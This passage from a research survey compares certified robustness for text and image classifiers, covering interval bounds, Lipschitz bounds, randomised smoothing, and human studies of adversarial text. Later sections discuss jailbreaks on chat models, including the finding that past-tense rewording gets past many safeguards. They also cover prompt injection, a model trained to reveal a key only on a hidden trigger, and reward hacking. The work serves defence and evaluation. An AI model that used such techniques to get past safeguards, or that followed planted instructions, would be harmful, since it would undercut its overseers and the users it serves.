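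Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by enclosing whole sentences. They formed the convex hull of the original sentence x and every sentence one replacement away. To cover up to δ replacements, they stretched the hull away from x by a factor of δ. If one replacement moves the sentence's embeddings by a and another, at a different position, moves them by b, making both gives x + a + b. That point is halfway between x + 2a and x + 2b, so it lies inside the hull for two replacements.

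The program has to run the first layer on every corner of the hull, and it uses ordinary ranges after that. With keyboard typos, the hull for a film-review sentence had at most 206 corners. If an attacker may also insert and delete characters and use any character in the dataset, one sentence can have 33,742 variants at distance 1. Stretching the hull doesn't work for insertions and deletions, so the method can't go beyond one edit when they are allowed. At that distance, it is slower than running the classifier on every variant.

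Network depth is another obstacle. Both 2019 studies used small networks, and Huang and colleagues expected the ranges to be looser in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on BERT because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. A function f has constant K if, for every pair of inputs u and v, |f(u) − f(v)| is at most K times the distance between u and v. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains that the constants of successive layers multiply. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together multiply distances by at most 6.

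This gives a quick proof for images. If the right label's score leads by 1.2 and that lead has Lipschitz constant 6 in the ℓ2 norm, every image less than 1.2/6 = 0.2 away gets the same label.

For text, the distance has to work for strings of different lengths and also between the layers of the network, where the symbols have become vectors. LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, uses the ERP distance, which extends Levenshtein distance to sequences of vectors. The program computes one factor for each stage:

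- **Embeddings.** One character edit moves the sequence by at most the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
- **Convolution.** A convolutional layer applies the same weights to each short window of text. Its factor is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices for the positions in the window.
- **Final scores.** The factor is the norm of the difference between the weights for the two labels.

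If these factors are 2, 3 and 0.1, one edit can shift the lead by at most their product, 0.6. If the right label leads by 1.5, the certified radius is 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, rounded down to 2, because two edits can remove at most 1.2 of the lead but three could remove 1.8. The calculation covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements, and takes only one run of the network.

The table gives results for a classifier of news topics (AG-News) with 74.80% clean accuracy. All figures are percentages of the test texts.

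| Edits | Correct under attack | Correct on every variant | Proved by IBP | Proved by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| 2 | 46.47 | – | – | 13.93 |

Checking every variant of one text took 29 seconds, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. But LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were robust to one edit. The share of texts robust to two edits could be anywhere from 13.93% to 46.47%.

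The proof also requires a less accurate classifier. On sentences from film reviews, ordinary training gave 87.2% clean accuracy and a Lipschitz constant of 129, and LipsLev could not prove any robustness. LipsLev's own training divides each layer's output by that layer's factor to keep the constant at 1 or below. This raised verified accuracy to 7.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

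LipsLev works only for convolutional classifiers, and the experiments used a single convolutional layer on characters. Modern language models are transformers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form. Their tokenisers can also turn one character edit into changes to several tokens, and nobody has a bound on the effect.

### Noise, masks and deletions

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with any depth or architecture. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. Changing the input slightly barely changes the distribution of the altered copies, so the share of copies that receive that label can't change much either.

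For an ℓ2 ball around an image, smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the network gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies, the smoothed label can't change within a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

Adding a small number to a word makes no sense, but a program can hide it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the Gaussian certificate and one for masking from the same argument. Suppose the program replaces each token with a blank with probability β, independently of the others, and an attacker has changed d tokens. With probability β^d, the blanks cover all the changed tokens, and the network then receives exactly what it could have received from the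 original. The attacker can affect only the remaining cases, so the label's share of the votes is still at least

p − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.9 and p = 0.95, this lower bound is 0.85 after one change, 0.54 after five and 0.48 after six. The label needs more than half the votes, so the certified radius is five words. Chen and colleagues show that no stronger guarantee is possible if p is all one knows about the network.

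Masking covers an ℓ0 ball, so it works for a few changed pixels as well as for replaced words. It doesn't cover insertions, because masking a word doesn't shorten the text, so a text with an added word stays longer than the original. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes random tokens instead. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good". Texts of different lengths can therefore become identical, and random deletion alone is enough to protect against insertions, deletions and replacements.

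The bound has the same form as for masking, with the deletion rate in place of β and the number of Levenshtein edits in place of d. The proof uses the longest sequence of tokens that the original and edited texts share.

In the *RS-Del* experiments, a classifier labeled program files as harmless or malicious from their raw bytes. Without smoothing, it was 98.9% accurate. The third column is the radius the formula would give if every copy voted for the right label.

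| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 | 688 |

The median radius is at or near the maximum in every row, so it depends almost entirely on the deletion rate. A program can raise that rate only until the classifier fails. Files have so many bytes that a classifier can recognise most malware from half a per cent of them. But deleting each word of "The film was good" with 90% probability leaves nothing about two times in three.

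Guarantees from smoothing are also statistical. A program estimates p from perhaps thousands of copies of an input and uses a cautious lower bound, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The program must also run the model on that many copies for every input.

### Smoothing language models

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) applied deletion to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and made the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. For texts longer than average, the method keeps about the same number of tokens regardless of length. Compared with a fixed rate and with masking, this method and a further tuned version raised the mean certified radius by over 50% on average and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points.

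They also report that the median number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing one more replacement multiplies the number of texts by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude would be only four or five extra edits. Counting texts is still useful for comparing a Hamming radius with a Levenshtein radius, because a Levenshtein ball of the same radius is larger.

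Synonyms can also serve as the noise, but they may reduce accuracy more. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that the clean accuracy of SAFER, which smooths over synonyms, fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. The paper attributes the drop to SAFER's synonym network, which connects unrelated words.

For chat models, Chen and colleagues certified the safety detector, which classifies requests as harmful or harmless. Their best noise replaces tokens with random ones, which never gives a smaller certified radius than masking at the same p. On a set of harmful requests, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token replacements. A detector built on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41, but only for changes within a reserved stretch of the prompt. Their attack experiments use 20-token suffixes, far beyond either radius.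 The certificates cover only the detector's output, and certifying the chat model's reply remains difficult.

The defense in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens from the part of the prompt that carries its meaning. Suppose that part has 20 tokens and an attacker has changed two. If the defense keeps four, the chance that it avoids both changed tokens is (16 × 15)/(20 × 19), or 63%. If it keeps ten, the chance falls to 24%. Keeping fewer tokens strengthens the guarantee but makes the request harder to classify.

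Some guarantees depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, queries a chat model with several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that this works if the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails once at least k of its characters have changed. The guarantee does not cover a suffix that still works after that many changes, so it is weaker than a certified radius, which holds for every edit within the limit.

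### Two characters compared with 2/255

A proof of robustness at 2/255 for a CIFAR-10 image covers the roughly 10^2147 images made by changing each of its 3,072 values by up to two levels. People could hardly tell any of them from the original. A proof at two character edits covers a few hundred thousand strings for a sentence as short as "the film was good".

Both proofs rule out attacks that work on undefended models such as UniTok and BERT, but both cover much smaller changes than people tolerate. The usual image radius is four times as large as the proven one. Readers can follow a text with a typo in every word, so a text attacker has good reason to go beyond the two edits the proof covers.

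Image and text guarantees differ mainly in whether the right answer can change inside the radius. For an image at 2/255, it almost certainly stays the same. For text, it depends on the length and the task. Editing two characters will rarely turn a sports story into a business story, so a radius of two is safe for classifying news by topic, though small. For malware, Huang and colleagues use edit distance as a rough measure of the attacker's effort, since many attacks make a series of small changes. A radius of 137 bytes is therefore meaningful regardless of how the file looks.

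In a short sentence, changing a single character can reverse the correct label, as when "not good" becomes "now good". *AdaptDel* accordingly calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning. A large certified radius on a short review may therefore mean that the classifier ignores words that should change its prediction.

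## Unchanged meaning, and prompts with no original to stay close to

A proof of robustness shows that a model gives the same answer throughout a perturbation set. This is useful only if one answer is correct for the whole set. In text, a single edit can break this condition. For example, inserting "not" into "The film was good" reverses its meaning. Image researchers rely on a small radius to keep the correct answer unchanged instead of checking that it is, and the condition holds only approximately.

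### Images whose class changes inside the ball

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the norm ball as a way of propagating a label from one image to its neighbours. The norm is a crude guide for this. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is usually a large change in any ℓp norm, and two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look very different.

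Robustness inside the ball is therefore not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ bound of 0.3. They freely changed every pixel except those in the digit or next to it. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors, after a median of six attempts.

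Rando and colleagues cite this work when they call robustness in the ball necessary but not sufficient. But it is necessary only if the original label is right for every image in the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST by looking for the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, an image changed so that its correct label is different but the model still gives the same answer.

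Their algorithm slightly rotates or shifts training images of other digits, finds the one closest to the original, and uses it to alter the original within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a different digit.

| ℓ∞ radius | Label changed, altered by algorithm | Label changed, altered by hand |
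|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The experiments that rounded MNIST pixels to two levels used the same radius, 0.3. A network with perfect robust accuracy at that radius would misread some nearby image for at least a fifth of these digits.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate for perturbations up to radius 0.4. On the 100 images from their algorithm, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people see a different digit.

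Training for robustness made this problem worse. Of the images at radius 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the people's labels on 33%, and Mądry's network matched them on none.

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which people reliably mislabelled CIFAR-10 images after changes of 25/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even at 8/255, a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels.

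Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance, which would solve this problem, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every new image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. The argument doesn't rely on any property specific to pixels, so it also applies to text.

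### A distance that depends on direction

An imperfect distance can still improve on a norm. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a distance that depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its size. It defines a direction as unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label, and estimates the unsafe directions from training images of other classes.

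A program computes the threat of a perturbation δ of an image x by comparing x with a set of training images from other classes. For each training image, it divides how far δ moves x towards that image by half the distance between the two images. The threat is the largest of these ratios, or zero if δ moves x towards none of the training images.

Suppose each image has two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the only training image of another class is at (4, 0). Half the distance between them is 2. Moving to (1, 0) has a threat of 0.5, and moving to (2, 0) has a threat of 1. Moving to (0, 3) has a threat of zero, although it is the longest of the three moves, because it brings the image no closer to the other class. A limit of 1 would permit all three.

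The permitted set is convex, so gradient attacks can project back into it. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to work this way.

In their example, noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed some pixel value in a photograph of a rose hip by 240/255, thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and left the fruit recognisable. A fourth perturbation of the same ℓ∞ size turned the picture into one of another class, so no ℓ∞ radius can permit the first three and exclude the fourth.

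They then applied 30 kinds of corruption, at five severity levels, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Any ℓ∞ limit that excluded label-changing perturbations also excluded many harmless corruptions. The new measure separated the two groups much better, about as well as DreamSim, a neural network trained on people's judgements of similarity.

The exact version of the measure requires the right label for every possible image, which is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' result. The practical version uses 50 training images per class, and its use of half the distance is a rule of thumb. Fifty images don't cover every way to turn one object into another, so the measure may assign a low threat to some perturbations that change the label. The method also wouldn't carry over to texts of different lengths, because they can't be subtracted from each other.

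### What people think of adversarial sentences

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, start from the observation that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. (Texts that differ only in invisible or look-alike characters come close.) They list four kinds of constraint that an attack on text may have to meet:

- **Semantics:** the meaning stays the same.
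- **Grammaticality:** the changes introduce no grammatical errors.
- **Overlap:** the edited text shares most of its characters with the original, as an edit distance requires.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader would not suspect that someone had altered the text.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but can change the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

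Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that replace words with synonyms. TextFooler uses a greedy search, and the other attack is the genetic algorithm from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). That paper had reported that people classified the altered sentences correctly and found them similar to the originals. For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

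The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic algorithm, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. In one case, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The wording of the question probably explains part of the disagreement with the earlier study, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

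A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Workers who judged whether single sentences were real or altered by a computer were right 69.2% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study with 378 people, nine word-substitution attacks and three sets of reviews. Each person first judged five altered and five unaltered texts without seeing any originals. They then saw four more altered texts, first alone and later beside their originals. The table shows how often people gave the right label, how often they thought a computer had altered the text, and how well they thought the text kept its original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4.

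| Attack | Right label (%) | Thought altered (%) | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 2.11 |
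| Unaltered texts | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |

Across all the attacks, people gave 28.1% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.2% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Three of the attacks (BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack) take their replacements from a masked language model, and these replacements may change the meaning. For two of these three attacks, people labelled the altered texts little better than chance.

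A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, as when a positive review loses much of its content but is still positive. People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly but rated how well they preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. The first function of the norm ball requires only that the label stay the same, so TextFooler does better by that standard than its meaning scores suggest. In a task where the label depends on details, the same loss of meaning would change the label more often.

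The number of changed words affected how suspicious and unclear the texts seemed, but not whether people gave the right label, so a smaller word budget would not have prevented the label changes. The study used only reviews of up to 50 words, with roughly equal numbers of small and large changes, so the average might be different for an attacker's real output. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined automatic measures with human judgements, also found that most attacks produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

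Such label changes make robustness figures harder to interpret. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack keeps the right answer fixed. If an attack turns a positive review into a negative one and the model classifies it as negative, the evaluation counts a correct answer as an error. Measured robustness is therefore too low when the constraints are loose and too high when the search is weak.

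### Thresholds in place of a radius

Attackers use automatic checks to try to avoid changing the label. Most often, they compute embeddings of the original and altered sentences with a sentence encoder and accept the alteration only if the embeddings' cosine similarity is above a threshold.

A minimum cosine similarity between sentence embeddings again confines the perturbation to a ball, this time in embedding space. If both embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity. A threshold of 0.98 therefore permits every sentence whose embedding is within √0.04, or 0.2, of the original's.

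Morris and colleagues used people's judgements to set these thresholds. They asked workers whether swapping particular pairs of words would preserve a sentence's meaning, and raised the minimum similarity between word embeddings from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated sentences at several thresholds for whole-sentence similarity and chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning was unchanged. They also rejected any edit that introduced an error according to the grammar checker. The table shows how these changes affected TextFooler's attacks on BERT.

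| Dataset | Meaning, before (1–5) | Meaning, after (1–5) | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the attack's success had depended on edits that the stricter rules exclude. Some of the remaining examples are convincing. In one sentence, which recommends skipping a film and buying the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" switches BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

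The word threshold mattered most. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

The result doesn't show that BERT is robust to every edit that preserves meaning, because it covers only one greedy search over close synonyms, and a strict threshold also excludes many harmless rewordings. The study shows how much a comparison between attacks depends on their constraints. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm, but when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints). Comparing image attacks at the same ε avoids this problem.

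Another common check limits perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For n words to which the model gives probabilities p₁, …, p_n, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(−1/n). If every word has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Lowering the probability of one word to 1/10,000 raises it to 56 in a four-word text, but only to about 12 in a forty-word text. A limit on perplexity therefore catches strings of gibberish more easily than one odd word in a long review. It also doesn't preserve meaning, because changing "good" to "not good" reverses the meaning but leaves the text fluent.

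All these checks depend on models or rules that make mistakes. On a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, the encoder in TextFooler scored a correlation of 0.782 and a version of BERT scored 0.865, where 1 is perfect. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of adversarial texts, while people said the changes had introduced errors in 40.6%. As the number of changed words rose, the checker found more errors and people reported fewer.

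An attacker makes such mistakes more serious by searching among the texts that pass. If an encoder gives high similarity to a few pairs of sentences with opposite meanings, an attack that needs such a pair is likely to find one. Learned measures of image similarity have the same problem, since all of them are vulnerable to adversarial attack, according to Muthukumar and colleagues. A norm is a cruder measure, but an attacker can't make a program miscalculate it.

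### Rules that hold for every input

So far there has always been an original text with a right answer. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on a chat model's safeguards have no such starting point. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. For a classifier, the right output depends on the input. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the model returns "dog", nothing has gone wrong.
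2. To show an error without relabelling each new image, researchers therefore start from an original and limit the changes so that its label still applies. The norm ball provides this limit.
3. A rule such as "never produce harmful text" does not depend on the input. A harmful output breaks it whatever the prompt was.
4. There is then no label to preserve, so an attack prompt has no reason to stay close to any other prompt.
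5. Without such a limit, researchers lack a narrow, shared problem on which to compare attacks and defences.

The first two steps describe how image research works. The third is weaker than it looks, because the rule needs exceptions. Rando and colleagues point out that a prompt can ask a model to repeat harmful text that the prompt already contains. The output is harmful but reveals no meaningful new weakness. Whether an output is harmful is also a matter of judgement, and non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

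A ball is still possible despite the fourth step. Continuous adversarial training puts balls around known harmful requests, and some certificates cover a safety detector's output on nearby prompts. But the right response can change within such a ball. "How to build a bomb" is two character replacements away from "how to build a boat", so a model that refuses everything within that distance of the first request will also refuse the second. More importantly, the ball does not limit a real attacker, who gains just as much from a prompt far outside it.

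Gilmer and colleagues had already made this point about images. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to do. Some attackers must keep a given image's content, some need only avoid suspicion or deliver a message, and others can submit anything. A spammer who hides an advertisement in a picture designs the picture from scratch, so it has no original. They could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. Even in the popular example of subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

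Whether an attack has an original to stay close to therefore depends on the task, not on whether the input is text or an image. An attack on a film-review classifier starts from an original review and has to preserve its correct label, just as an attack on an image classifier does with an image, while a spam picture has no original or label to preserve. This seems like a difference between images and text mainly because recent research on text has concentrated on chat models.

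Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define what a model must never do, because an attacker can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions. This is their reply to the objection that a rule without exceptions should be easier to enforce than correct answers to every input. The fifth step is also partly a choice. As they acknowledge, researchers could agree to study only prefixes of a fixed length or a limited number of changes to a sentence, but have mostly preferred realistic attacks.

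### Text added to a prompt and patches on an image

The adversarial patch is the image counterpart of a fixed length of added text. The attacker may set every pixel in one region of the image to any value but can't change the rest, which limits where the changes are but not how large they are. Gilmer and colleagues compare patches to their own attack on the backgrounds of MNIST digits, which also changed pixels without any limit on their values.

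An attacker who appends 20 tokens to a prompt has the same kind of freedom as one who places a patch on an image. The original prompt stays intact, but each added token can be any item in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10^90 possible additions. An 8 × 8 patch, which covers one sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 photograph, has about 10^462 possible versions. A small ε does not describe what the attacker can do in either case.

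The comparison is weaker for label preservation. People can still see the cat in a photograph when a patch covers one corner. A patch can change the correct label by hiding a small object or showing a new one, but it doesn't alter the pixels around it. Added words, however, can change the meaning of everything before them. For example, adding "said no guest ever" to "I loved this hotel" turns praise into criticism.

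The comparison works best for prompt injection. The model should carry out the user's task as if the planted instructions weren't there, however the attacker words them. Planted facts are a harder case, because the user's task may depend on them. The attacker often has a clear goal too, such as making the model send an email without permission. Rando and colleagues still count prompt injections as unbounded attacks, because they can be any length and can unfold over several turns of a conversation.

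Comparing a jailbreak suffix to an image patch describes what the attacker can change, but it does not provide a label that the change must preserve. Limiting suffixes to 20 tokens would make two experiments comparable, but a defence that passed the test could still fail against a reworded request.

### Clear tests of failure without a ball

Schwinn and colleagues agree with most of this diagnosis and propose choosing objectives that are easier to measure. A test might check only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Researchers could also compare attacks by how much they raise the probability of a chosen response, without using another language model to judge the output.

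Their most useful proposal is a model trained to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The designers know that a successful prompt exists because they trained the model to respond to it. If an attack fails, they know the search was too weak, whereas in ordinary tests of chat models a failed attack can be mistaken for robustness.

These objectives still have no original prompt to stay close to, because a ban on slurs applies to every input, just as a ban on harmful text does. But they show that a problem can have a clear test of success without a norm ball, which weakens the claim that progress is hard to measure because there is no original.

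Schwinn and colleagues also raise the main objection, that progress on simplified problems may not carry over to real ones. Image defences that did well against ℓp attacks have failed against simple colour changes. People, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense gets past the safeguards of many language models, and a benchmark built around a hidden key would probably not have revealed this. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present simple objectives as a supplement to work on realistic attacks. Rando and colleagues likewise recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, while defending realistic demonstrations for security.

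Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid the problem by choosing tasks in which failure is well defined, so nobody has to decide what counts as harmful. They study retrievers and rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query, and reward models, which score a chat model's answers, often to guide its training. An attack succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage outrank the relevant ones, or makes an answer that people rejected score higher than the one they chose.

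Their search for edits tries 256 candidates at each step, for up to 512 steps, with no limit on distance. They report the average number of steps an attack needs alongside its success rate, so one model can count as more robust than another even if both eventually fail. But hundreds of edits could in principle make an irrelevant passage relevant, so the evaluation again relies on the assumption that the right answer stays the same.

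A second attack carries less of this risk. It inserts a random, unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer, much as an image attack adds a patch to a photograph. Any rise in the score counts as an error, because the extra sentence should not make the text better.

Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while combining methods improved both robustness and ordinary performance. Reward models trained this way also reduced reward hacking, in which a chat model learns to exploit errors in the scores it is trained on. The work is therefore somewhat relevant to chat models, although it offers no test for their open-ended replies.
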